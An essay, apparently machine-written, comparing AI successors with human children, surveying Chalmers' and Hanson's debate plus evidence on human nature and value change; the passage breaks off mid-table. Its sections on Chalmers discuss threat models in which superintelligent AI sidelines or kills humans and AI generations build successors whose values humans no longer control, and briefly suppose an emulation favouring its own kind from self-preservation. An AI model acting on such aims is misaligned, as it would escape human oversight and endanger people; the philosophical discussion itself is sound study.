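# Do AI successors differ in kind from human children? Generational value change and its limits as a comparison

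## Why compare AI successors to the next human generation?

An AI successor is an artificial system, or a society of such systems, that comes to hold most of the power humans hold now. None exists yet. Philosophers of artificial intelligence have long asked whether one would be a catastrophe for people, and one way to approach the question is to compare AI successors with human children. Each human generation gives way to a younger one. The young start out helpless, become stronger than their parents, and usually end up with somewhat different values (the things an agent wants for their own sake). Older people have often found this hard to bear, but the arrangement mostly works, and few people think we should stop having children because of it.

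If AI successors are relevantly like a next human generation, much of the alarm about them looks like the complaints older people have long made about the young. But the long human experience of being replaced is little comfort if AI successors differ from children in some way that matters. The economist Robin Hanson gave the comparison its best-known statement in 2012, in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers.

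### Chalmers' two worries

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took up an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would therefore be better at designing machines, so it could build something better than itself, and that machine could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Chalmers wanted a version with premises that a critic could accept or reject one at a time, and for that he needed some terms. AI, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

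1. Unless some defeater intervenes, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
4. So, if nothing defeats the process, AI++ will arrive within a few centuries.

Chalmers meant these timescales to be conservative, since many advocates of the idea expected AI within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. Chalmers expected AI mainly because he thought the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate on a computer. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Progress since then has been much faster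 than that timetable suggests, though little in what follows depends on when human-level AI arrives.

Chalmers worried about what would happen to people once such systems exist, including how the systems would treat them. Humans and AI systems may compete for the same space and energy, and he pointed out that systems which evolved by reproducing as much as they could are not especially likely to defer to another species. He saw four possible outcomes for humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration, which means becoming superintelligent ourselves. He favoured integration, even though it would probably require people to give up their biological brains.

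The other worry is that what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what the AI++ values, and values can do harm without being hostile. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral on human existence. He thinks nobody should expect humans to survive alongside it in the long run. Humans' prospects are unclear at best if a system values them only as one case of conscious or intelligent life. Getting the first system's values right is also not enough, because each generation of systems builds the next. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful new system immediately, with no time to get its values just right.

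### Hanson's reply

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium on Chalmers' article, with 26 commentaries, and Hanson's contribution was *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012). Hanson did not think the worries were foolish. He agreed that mental capacities would increase vastly within centuries, and that stronger and weaker creatures would then come into conflict. His complaint was that Chalmers had described something generic. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

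1. Human capacity, including mental capacity, has grown throughout history, and the growth has sped up.
2. Values have changed throughout history as well.
3. Generations whose lives overlap compete for resources, and older generations care which loyalties the younger ones keep.
4. Chalmers' fear of bad treatment is a case of competition over resources, and his fear of the wrong values is a case of concern about loyalties.
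5. So both fears are ordinary conflicts between generations, and anyone who thinks AI calls for a special worry owes a special reason.

Hanson bases his argument about growth on rough doubling times. The number of human foragers grew from ten thousand to ten million over about a million years, doubling roughly every hundred thousand years. Farming populations doubled about every thousand years, and over the last century the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Each change of era therefore made growth roughly sixty to a hundred times faster, and another such change would give an economy that doubles every few months or less. Hanson concludes that a civilisation with superintelligence would simply continue this trend. He adds that the capacity of the whole civilisation matters more than that of an individual alone. By that measure, he thinks people today are already as far beyond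 their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago at many mental tasks as those ancestors were beyond a mouse.

Chalmers was unconvinced by Hanson's extrapolation. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he considered one of the trends Hanson mentions, the Flynn effect, which is the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade in rich countries. Over three centuries that comes to 90 points, which might be enough for AI+ but is far less than the difference between a mouse and a human. Cultural and economic growth took a hundred thousand years to produce the larger increase, and Chalmers found no argument in Hanson for another one within a few hundred. He seems right that the extrapolation has little support, since it rests on three eras and the two transitions between them. But this weakens the comparison with children less than one might expect, because Hanson could be wrong that ordinary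 trends lead to superintelligence and still be right about the sort of conflict that follows once it arrives.

The claims about conflict are easier to accept. Adults have power over infants, and the middle-aged often have power over the very old. Natural selection gave people enough sympathy for vulnerable kin to keep the species going, although in severe shortages people have killed infants, the elderly and strangers. In market economies, people save during their strong years and live on the savings later. Those who owe them the money mostly pay, though some of it is lost to fraud, taxation and inflation. Elders have also long indoctrinated children to stay loyal to clan, religion, nation and custom, but the effects can fade quickly. Hanson suspects that most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike many of the changes in our loyalties since then.

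Conflicts between generations, in Hanson's sense, include both a late pension payment and the killing of the old in a famine. Classifying a conflict as generational therefore doesn't settle how severe it is, and Chalmers was mostly worried about severity.

Hanson says more about severity in a short comment from the same period on a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had warned that advanced AI might destroy people and the things they value as a side effect of pursuing something else. A later forum post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reprints the comment in full. Hanson observes that values have changed faster whenever capacity has changed faster, while lifespans have held steady or lengthened. People therefore see more change in a lifetime, and older people spend more of their lives alongside younger people who are stronger than they are and whose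 outlook differs more from their own. To show that this argument doesn't depend on machines, Hanson quotes a passage from the chapter and replaces its references to machines or AI with "descendants". In his view, it hardly matters whether our descendants are mechanical or biological, or whether their strength comes from intelligence or raw physical power.

By Hanson's reasoning, faster change produces more conflict, so very fast change could produce very severe conflict. He and Chalmers can therefore agree that the handover to AI might be worse than any before it. They disagree about whether the conflict would be of the same kind as in earlier handovers.

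The disagreement has practical stakes. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until developers knew how to build AI with a transparent design and stable, desirable goals. Hanson called people who would do this "value totalitarians", by analogy with political totalitarians. He meant central powers that try to prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling in detail everything related to values. He said that parents teach values to their children, but that most people are revolted by the thought of a child trained so thoroughly that it can no longer question what it learned. He doubted that the plan was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power it would require, but he agreed that it belonged on the list of possible responses. One participant in the forum discussion was confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject Hanson's description of their view.

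### Is anything we make a descendant?

Hanson's word substitution works only if "descendant" is the right word. He uses it loosely for things that originate from us and whose form and details come from us and resemble our own, whether or not they are biological.

Hanson keeps to this usage in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he compares AI systems with people who might one day settle in space. He rejects the argument that, to be safe, nobody should leave Earth because space is much bigger and its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. He thinks it may make sense to promote one's own side once both groups exist. But before any space people exist, he sees no general evolutionary reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant relative to another, though he makes some allowance for people who expect their personal descendants to be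 badly suited to space. On his account, AI systems are descendants who spread out through the range of possible minds, much as settlers would spread out through physical space.

The example is persuasive about settlers, but surely in part because readers picture them as human, with human attachments and a human sense of what is worth having. The comparison assumes that AI systems would resemble the settlers in this respect, which is the point in dispute.

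The breadth of the definition causes another problem. A commenter on *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* objected that we could also call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our "child" or "descendant", but that this would not give us a reason to adopt similar policies for weapons, viruses and children. The commenter offered this objection on behalf of Muehlhauser and Salamon, but expected their actual response to be very different.

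Both examples fit Hanson's wording fairly well, since people made them and their details reflect what the makers knew and wanted. A defender of Hanson could answer that a warhead has no mind, and so does not echo us in the way that counts. That seems a fair answer, but it gives up the broad definition. If only some kinds of echo make a thing a descendant, someone has to say which kinds. The objector is asking for this kind of specific argument, one showing that advanced AI would be like our descendants in the ways that matter.

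Hanson presumes that AI successors are like human children until someone shows an interesting difference, while the objector won't accept the comparison until someone shows a likeness. Neither presumption seems worth much without examining the specific ways children and AI systems might differ.

The objector also answered the charge of brainwashing. Developers have limited resources and must decide which systems to build. If they choose to build AI that is friendly to humans instead of AI that is unfriendly, a critic can say that they are brainwashing the AI or cruelly preventing the unfriendly kind from existing, but the critic could say the same about the opposite choice. The unfriendly kind is probably much easier to build, but the objector denies that this makes a moral difference. The reply has some force against Hanson, because his horror of indoctrination draws on the case of a child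 who already has a nature for the training to override, and it is less clear that an AI system has anything comparable before its developers train it. But the reply does not address Hanson's concern about how much power somebody would need to stop every other team from choosing differently.

### The differences Hanson allowed

Hanson says near the end of *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* that interesting work on the subject should concentrate on how future conflicts between generations might differ from past ones, and he suggests some possibilities. Longer lives or faster growth could mean that more generations are alive at once, with larger differences in peak capacity among them. People might copy minds directly instead of growing new ones from infancy, which could keep a new generation's values closer to those of the old. And if designers could encode values explicitly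 and transparently, indoctrination might become easier and more reliable.

Of Hanson's candidates, only the crowding of generations would hurt the older generation. Copying and explicit encoding would both help it, at least if it controlled the process. Chalmers had made a related point in 2010, when he separated human-based AI (enhanced people or emulations of human brains) from AI that people design in some other way. Emulations would probably have the same basic values as the people they came from, but their circumstances could still make their values diverge. For example, an emulation with an ordinary wish for self-preservation might come to care more about emulations than about everyone else. Another participant in the discussion of Hanson's comment thought Hanson's critique made sense for emulations but not for other AI, because only with other AI do developers have to get the right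 values into the machine in the first place. How reassuring Hanson's candidates should be therefore depends on how people build AI.

At present, developers shape an AI system's values mostly by training. The leading systems are built around large language models. These are neural networks, computer programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers first train the network on a vast body of text, most of it by human writers. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the settings slightly to make that continuation more likely. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text in the style of almost any kind of writer. Developers then train it further on behaviour they have chosen. They show it examples of good responses,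 and they have human raters, other AI models or automatic checks score responses it produces. Further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more common. This process gives the model a set of dispositions that nobody enters directly, and developers find out what they are largely by testing. Chalmers anticipated the difficulty in 2010, when he noted that the makers of a learning system can influence its final state only indirectly, through the starting state, the learning algorithm and the learning process, for instance by rewarding certain kinds of action.

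So copying is now possible, but it gives the older generation less than Hanson had in mind. Developers can duplicate a finished model exactly, and thousands of copies will then share the same dispositions, but this doesn't ensure that any human shares them. Explicit encoding barely exists yet. Some developers write down the values they want a model to have and use the document in training, but the dispositions the model learns can differ from those values.

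### What keeps ordinary generational conflict tolerable

If neither side can rely on a presumption, the next question is why handing the world to human children is not usually a disaster. One participant in the same forum discussion observed that people may well have different values from their ancestors, but do not typically have both the capability and the desire to exterminate them. Four mechanisms seem to explain most of what restrains that desire and capability, and Hanson's own account of generational conflict contains most of the elements of this explanation.

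Children are born with much the same emotions as their parents, and parents and children usually grow attached to each other. They may disagree about religion or politics, but neither has to explain to the other why pain is bad or company is good. Their shared nature and affection also protect the very young and the very old, who can do little to protect themselves.

For most of history, values have also changed slowly from one generation to the next. A grandmother may dislike what her grandchildren believe, but she can usually understand it, argue with it and perhaps move towards it. Laws and customs have time to adjust, and most people die before values have changed very much.

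Adult human generations also have comparable power, in that they differ only modestly in what each can do to the other or offer the other. Older people own property, hold offices, vote and know things that younger people need to know. An individual may become frail and dependent, but an entire older generation does not become useless and defenceless all at once, so the young have practical reasons to deal with it on reasonable terms.

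Finally, old and young live under the same laws, and the same courts enforce their contracts. The young have a stake in rules that protect the old because they expect to be old one day. Hanson's preferred remedy for generational conflict, strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, relies on this mechanism. Chalmers replied that the power gap between humans and AI+ would undermine it.

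None of the four mechanisms is perfectly reliable even among humans, as the famines and the pensions eroded by inflation show, so AI successors are not a special case just because a mechanism works less well for them. A difference between AI successors and human children is a difference in kind if it makes at least one of these mechanisms fail, and a difference of degree if it only weakens them. A mechanism has weakened if it still influences how the stronger party behaves, though less than before, and reinforcing it would help. It has failed if it no longer has that influence and reinforcing it would not restore it. For example, if a pension loses a third of its value to inflation, the protection has weakened, and a better contract could repair it. If the people who owe the pension have no reason to pay and nobody can make them, the protection has failed, and a better contract would not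 help.

By this test, many striking differences do not count as differences in kind. A successor might run on silicon or have no childhood and still leave all four mechanisms working. A difference in kind need not mean disaster either, because the mechanisms can partly replace one another. Strangers who feel no affection for each other live peacefully under the same laws, and families mostly rely on affection rather than courts. If AI successors did not share our nature, law might still work, provided that it did not itself depend on that shared nature.

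## How much of their parents' values do children get from a shared human nature?

Children have much the same basic emotions as their parents because nearly the same genes build both generations' brains. Critics of Hanson's comparison often start from this fact. They argue that a new human generation may differ greatly from the old one, but only within limits set by its biology, and that an artificial system has no such biology.

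The argument works only if humans share a nature and that nature determines enough of what people value to affect how one generation treats another. The case for a shared nature is fairly strong. It is harder to say how much that nature determines, and this is what Hanson and his critics disagree about.

### Why nearly everyone has the same mental machinery

Among people who worry about AI, a common source for this idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argues from the way sexual reproduction works:

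1. Anything sophisticated in an organism, such as an eye or an emotion, depends on many genes working together. Biologists call this a complex adaptation.
2. Evolution has to assemble it gene by gene. If gene B helps only those who also carry gene A, then B brings little advantage until A is common.
3. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one independently of the others. The chance that somebody has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Almost nobody benefits, so natural selection has almost nothing to work on.
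4. Evolution can therefore build complex adaptations only from genes that nearly everyone already has. By the time an adaptation is sophisticated, nearly every member of the species has some version of it.

Individuals still differ, but only in small ways. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, though both have wings. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of brains, and that Einstein's had almost the same design as anyone else's. As evidence for this shared design, he cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits so common across cultures that fieldworkers hardly bother to report them, such as telling stories, making promises and feeling sexual jealousy. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes, because neither sex can replace the other.

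Tooby and Cosmides had already made a fuller version of the argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They distinguish a person's innate psychology, the mechanisms that genes specify, from the manifest psychology that those mechanisms produce in particular surroundings. People with the same innate psychology can turn out very differently if they grow up in different places. Tooby and Cosmides compare this with ants, whose diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen but could never make her a dog.

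Tooby and Cosmides argue that human genes vary as much as they do because of disease. Parasites evolve quickly to exploit the body chemistry of their hosts, so it helps to have different proteins from one's neighbours. They compare this to three houses built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot spread to the other two, though their layouts are identical. On this view, most inherited differences in personality are side effects of such variation, or random noise.

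One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm by itself, because B keeps a fifth of its advantage. That seems right, and it makes "nearly universal" a tendency more than a law. Still, even if half the population carried each of the six genes, only one person in 64 would have the full set. Other readers cited species in which animals of the same sex come in distinct forms. A defender replied that the whole species can carry the genes for both forms, and the environment switches one of them on. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a later post on the same site, presents Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's view that minor adaptations can spread quickly through a population and have powerful effects, even if there has been no time for new complex ones.

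The most important objection for relations between generations came from a commenter, who argued that the capacity for pity may be a complex adaptation that nearly everyone has, but that its strength varies enormously between people and situations, and psychopaths seem to have none. How the young treat the old depends on how much pity they feel, which we can't infer from the fact that nearly everyone can feel it. A shared nature can also set people against each other, because if everyone wants high status for themselves, they can't all have it.

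Yudkowsky also accepts, in reply to a comment, that the principle doesn't hold for human artefacts or ideas, because designers can change many parts at once in a coordinated way. The argument therefore applies to minds that come from sexual reproduction, whoever their parents are, and gives no assurance about engineered ones. AI systems designed from scratch fall outside it, but so would human descendants with extensively redesigned brains. Hanson is right to the extent that the division isn't simply between biology and machinery.

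### Understanding a different kind of mind

A shared nature also helps people work out what others want. Shanahan's *Satori Before Singularity* (2012) begins with Wittgenstein's remark that we would not understand a lion even if it could talk. Shanahan takes this to mean that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes a creature's biology, values and culture. On this view, an AI+ would be even harder to understand than a lion. Shanahan thinks that the benevolent and psychopathic machines of popular fiction are both human stereotypes, drawn from the values of modern Western society.

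Humans think of themselves as subjects divided from the world, and Shanahan counts the fear of one's own death among the signs of this division. He suggests that an AI without our biological heritage might not have the division. We could not appeal to such an AI's fear of death or sense of self, as we can with practically every human adult, but its strangeness would give us no particular reason to expect hostility.

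This seems to be a real difference between AI successors and children. A grandmother who dislikes her grandson's politics can usually guess what he is afraid of. But Shanahan's concept of a form of life includes culture as well as biology, so a system that has learned from human writing might share part of ours. And if an AI+ is inscrutable, we have less reason to be confident in either forecasts of disaster or reassurances.

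### What twins and adopted children show

Most of the measurements concern how people differ rather than what they have in common. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in an attitude that comes from genetic differences, and c² is the share that comes from surroundings the twins have in common. In the simplest model, identical twins should correlate at h² + c² and fraternal twins at ½h² + c², so doubling the gap between the two correlations gives h². Differences between identical twins come from experiences that only one of them had or from errors in measurement.

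*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites earlier correlations for authoritarianism of 0.88 between identical twins and 0.60 between fraternal twins, after correction for measurement error. The simple formula, which doubles the difference between the two correlations, gives a heritability of 0.56, with 0.32 for shared environment and 0.12 for everything else.

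Twin studies assume that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the attitude being studied. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) defend this assumption in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*. Some parents wrongly believe that their fraternal twins are identical, yet identical twins still resemble each other more than these fraternal twins do. Studies of twins who grew up apart also find that identical twins are more alike. In a large American sample, with supporting results from Australia, Alford and colleagues found that genes played an important part in political attitudes and a smaller part in party identification.

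Estimates of genetic influence on political attitudes vary a good deal. Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg (2015), in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, report a combined analysis by Hatemi and colleagues of several groups and measures of political attitudes. On average, genes accounted for 40% of the variation, surroundings that twins shared for 18%, and individual surroundings for 42%. An earlier study estimated the heritability of conservatism at 0.56 among twins who grew up apart. Another found no sign of genetic influence before the age of 20, but a clear influence afterwards.

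Kandler and colleagues added parents and other siblings to the usual twin design, surveying 5,089 people from 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They measured authoritarianism, roughly a preference for order, obedience and convention, and social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. Parents passed on authoritarianism through upbringing as well as genes, but the team found no significant effect of upbringing on social dominance orientation. After correction for measurement error, individual experience accounted for 14% of the variation in authoritarianism and 37% in social dominance orientation. Surroundings that only the twins shared affected authoritarianism in adulthood but not at 15. The team suspects that twins influence each other or have friends in common. The scales had only four questions each and were not very reliable, and the study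 could not separate the effects of age from those of birth period.

Adoption studies show more directly what parents pass on without genes. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, both parents influenced their children through genes and, separately, through upbringing. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and upbringing for general political orientation and egalitarianism. Parents' influence therefore lasts well into adulthood, even on children they are not related to.

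In *Missing compared to what?*, Feldman and Ramachandran (2018) are sceptical about how much of this we should credit to genes. When parents teach a trait to their children, relatives come to resemble each other in a way that can look genetic. They give the example of IQ, whose heritability one research group estimated at 0.75, later at 0.67, and then at 0.31 in a 1982 analysis that gave cultural inheritance a share of 0.42. They add that we cannot tell from a heritability figure, whether 5% or 95%, if changing people's surroundings would change the trait.

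Another reason these figures cannot settle the dispute with Hanson is that heritability measures the sources of variation within a population. Genes give almost everyone two lungs, but the number varies so little that a twin study would have almost nothing to explain. A twin study would miss a universal dislike of pain for the same reason. An adopted child and her adoptive parents differ in many of the genes that vary between people, but they still share whatever genes make people human. Heritability, whether high or low, therefore cannot show whether humans have a shared nature. The studies do show that parents have only limited control over their children's political values.

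### A common map of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work bears more directly on what people share. Schwartz asked people in many countries to rate how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors* lists the ten basic values in his theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. People who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the values on the opposite side. Someone who prizes tradition, for instance, will probably also prize conformity and be less keen on stimulation.

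Some evidence links this pattern to biology. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) combined many genetic variants associated with neuroticism into one score. The score's relation to people's values rose and fell smoothly around Schwartz's circle, as one would expect if neighbouring values had related causes.

The circle shows which values go together, but little about which ones people put first. A devout farming village and a student commune could both fit it, even though each might find the other's priorities appalling. Researchers also choose the values that respondents rate, so these surveys are unlikely to reveal a value that nobody thought to include. Schwartz traces the ten values partly to biological needs and partly to the need to coordinate with others and keep groups going. Any society of cooperating agents would have these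 social needs. If they explain much of the circle, AI successors who lived in societies might come to share some of our values without our genes.

### Hanson's pliable humans

Hanson thinks the critics greatly underrate how far culture can change people. He discussed this in a series of recorded conversations in 2023, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. When the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pressed him for examples of changes that people from the past would reject, Hanson said that we no longer worship our ancestors' gods or honour family lineages, that we show less respect to elders and talk back to authority, and that we care more about romance and less about devotion to family. He told the AI researcher Katja Grace that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be, and asked whether she agreed that, given time, they could change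 to any degree.

Hanson returned to the point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts superhuman AI would kill everyone. Some people had told him that human desires are much less pliable than those of AI systems. He saw "much less difference there", because culture already makes humans quite pliable. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares considered changes in human values unimportant because they thought culture minor compared with DNA.

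The historical examples are good evidence that biology doesn't fix religion or family life, but they are compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's account. On that account, people with the same innate mechanisms can have very different manifest values, so we should expect many differences between cultures. A culture whose members cared about nothing we could recognise as a human concern would be evidence against the account, but Hanson's list contains no such culture. People who care more about romance than about their lineage, for example, have changed the balance between two attachments that most humans can feel.

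Tooby and Cosmides also give a reason to doubt that training shapes an AI in the same way that culture shapes a child. They argue that surroundings can only affect a mind through mechanisms it already has, so every claim about learning depends on a claim about the learner's innate psychology. Hanson argues that people teach the young by pressing them to act as if they shared their elders' values, until eventually they do, and that developers will do much the same with AI because customers will want it. He may be right, but the method works on children who want approval and are attached to the people teaching them. A learner without those feelings might behave correctly under the same pressure for quite different reasons.

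Mowshowitz instead replied that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after the initial shock, would see a lot of good in our world and on reflection accept most of our values. Much ancient worship was practical, and someone who prayed to Apollo to get results might not mind stopping once prayer was no longer useful. Mowshowitz said he would mostly be fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, and he credited this to specific features of biological humans. Hanson answered that many attitudes to marriage, children, nation and death do not seem practical to the people who hold them, and that arguments rarely change values anyway. Neither had much evidence about what the ancients would think. A devout Egyptian, told that nobody now tends the dead properly, might find our world harder to accept than Mowshowitz supposes.

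### Which values are the core ones?

Grace replied to Hanson by distinguishing two sorts of values. Instrumental values, which are things people want as a means to something else, change a lot. She suggested that the core values underlying them, such as experiencing happiness, have barely changed. If she is right, Hanson's examples mostly show people finding new ways to get what humans have always wanted.

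Hanson objected first that the ancients didn't care much about happiness compared with us. His more interesting objection is that people cannot tell which of their values are core. Grace had worried about AI systems that only wanted profit, and Hanson pointed out that people want profit too. She thought people wanted it mainly to be liked, and he asked how anyone would know. People may want profit to be liked, or the reverse. They may want sex to have children, or to impress their friends. Grace agreed that people often don't know.

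In Lantz's version, Hanson also asks how abstract a core value is supposed to be. Someone might not mind if a particular song disappeared, so long as people still liked hip hop. They might let hip hop go if people still liked music, and let music go if people still enjoyed something difficult and expressive. Hanson could find no principle for deciding where to stop. This is a serious problem for the idea of a fixed core, because almost any change in values looks like continuity if we describe the values vaguely enough. It also weakens my reply above on romance and lineage, since calling both "attachments" makes them look alike by describing them more abstractly.

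If nobody can tell core values from instrumental ones, though, Hanson cannot show that core values have changed either. People can also recognise that something they value is missing without knowing exactly what it is. Grace imagined a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger, and she was sure it would lack whatever she cares about. Sometimes we can test whether a desire is purely instrumental by taking away the further purpose and seeing whether the desire remains. People who use contraception still want sex, so they evidently don't want it only as a means to having children.

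Relations between generations may not depend on finding the one correct level of description. The old need the young to understand suffering and to mind, at least somewhat, when the old suffer. Human values have stayed constant enough for that through all the changes on Hanson's list, though not constant enough to preserve anybody's religion.

### Affection for infants and the old

Hanson relies on one part of human nature, sympathy for vulnerable kin, which he attributes to natural selection. Tooby and Cosmides also say that humans probably have complex mechanisms for helping relatives.

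In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when helping a relative can evolve. A gene that makes its carriers help a relative tends to spread if rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and c is the number the helper gives up. For a parent and child, r is one half, so the child has to gain more than twice what the parent gives up. Infants can gain a lot because their whole reproductive lives are ahead of them. Helping a parent who will have no more children spreads the gene only if that parent still helps grandchildren or other kin. The rule therefore explains love of infants better than care for the very old, and humans living among AI successors would be in the position of the old.

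The feeling also varies between people. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, found that genes account for some of the differences in attachment, trust and altruism. But affection doesn't depend on kinship, since adoptive parents love children who aren't related to them. Presumably the feeling responds to cues such as a helpless infant in one's care. An artificial mind could in principle have a similar response to humans, but it shares no genes with us, so the response would have to come from something other than Hamilton's rule.

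One candidate is domestication. A commenter on Hanson's 2025 post quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems with dogs. Breeders select strongly against aggression towards people, so most dogs are friendly. Developers, customers and regulators similarly favour AI systems that are helpful and do no harm. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and he counts AI systems as domesticated because humans still decide which ones to develop and release.

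The comparison with dog breeding is encouraging, with two reservations. First, dogs descend from social mammals, so breeders could build on an existing capacity for attachment, whereas AI developers may be selecting for friendly behaviour without knowing what produces it. Second, domestication in Boudry's sense lasts only as long as humans control reproduction. Chalmers expected each generation of AI systems to build the next, and the systems would then decide whether their successors cared about people. Human parents also lose control of their children, but they face this problem to a lesser degree because their children cannot easily remove the capacity for affection from the grandchildren.

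## Is change between human generations slow, and does speed matter?

Shared human nature may limit how far values can shift between generations. Older people also benefit from the slow pace of change, which gives people and laws time to adjust. Critics of Hanson's comparison argue that AI successors would take this time away. Whether they are right depends on how fast human values change now and whether speed matters as much as they assume.

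### What four decades of surveys show

Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. They have completed seven waves, about five years apart. The survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024) combines their results with those of a similar European survey. Each wave has new participants, so the data show how a population's answers change, but not how any one person's do.

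Most survey answers have changed little. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States have some of the longest records, and of 56 questions asked there between 1981 and 2020, only a few show a shift of more than 0.8 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift that large puts the average person at the end of the period further in the direction of the change than about 79% of people at the start.

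Attitudes to homosexuality are the main exception, and they changed a great deal in most of the eight countries. Attitudes to divorce and euthanasia also changed considerably in some of them. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in the latest. Over the same period, Australians' average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 means always justifiable. In Pakistan, the share naming obedience rose from 32% to 49%, while the average rating of divorce rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

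*World Value Drift*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes figures for how much the spread between countries' average answers grew: 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on obedience in children.

Someone who was twenty in 1981 is now in their mid-sixties, so all of this happened within one adult life. An Australian of that age has seen opinion on divorce change from mild disapproval to fairly general acceptance, while opinion on most other things stayed roughly the same.

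### New people or changed minds?

A population's values can change because adults change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different values take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is the people born in the same period. Lifespan limits how fast cohort replacement can happen. If adult life lasts about sixty years, only a quarter of the adult population turns over in fifteen years.

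The two processes are hard to separate. A person's age and the survey year determine their birth year, so no single survey can show whether a seventy-year-old is conservative because of age, upbringing or recent events. Mockaitis, Kumpikaitė-Valiūnienė and colleagues (2025), in *Between Past and Present*, used six surveys of Lithuanians from 2010 to 2020, with 11,199 respondents, and grouped Schwartz's basic values into four broad types. They found that age, period and birth cohort all affected openness to change and conservation, but found only age and period effects on values concerned with one's own success or with the welfare of others.

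A simpler method compares two statistical models of the same answers. The first predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone, and the second also lets each cohort's average change at a constant rate over time. The ratio τ is the variation explained by the first model divided by the variation explained by the second. In artificial data, τ is 0.98 when adults never change their minds and 0.07 when all cohorts start with the same opinion and shift together.

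For American attitudes to homosexuality, τ is about 0.67, so birth cohort explains most of the change, but many adults must also have changed their minds. In Sweden the two processes contributed about equally. Across the eight countries, opinions on subjects that people find hard to discuss, such as abortion and suicide, tend to change more by cohort replacement. Adults revise their confidence in institutions more readily. For instance, Argentines' trust in the courts changed around the time of the trials of the former military rulers.

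*Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* (Ruck, Bentley and Lawson, 2018) found even more stability. The study scored people from 109 countries on secularisation and on tolerance of things such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality. In about nine countries out of ten, it found no sign that a birth cohort's scores depended on when the cohort was surveyed. This is hard to reconcile with the Swedish figure, but the test used only five waves of surveys and could easily have missed gradual change.

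Human values sometimes change faster. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* describes cultural change as usually taking decades or longer, but cites research showing that war altered people's religiosity within a few years in Uganda, Sierra Leone and Tajikistan. The critics are right that human values usually change slowly, but much of this slowness comes from people keeping most of the values they formed when young and living for a long time.

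### Do values change faster when economies grow faster?

If Hanson is right that values change faster when capacity grows faster, change between human generations need not be slow. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he attributes many of the earlier changes in values to genes and most of today's to culture. The table applies his doubling times to a sixty-year adult life, and its last row assumes a sixtyfold speed-up.

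| Era | Time for one doubling | Doublings in 60 years | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 100,000 years | 0.0006 | 400,000 years |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 0.06 | 4,000 years |
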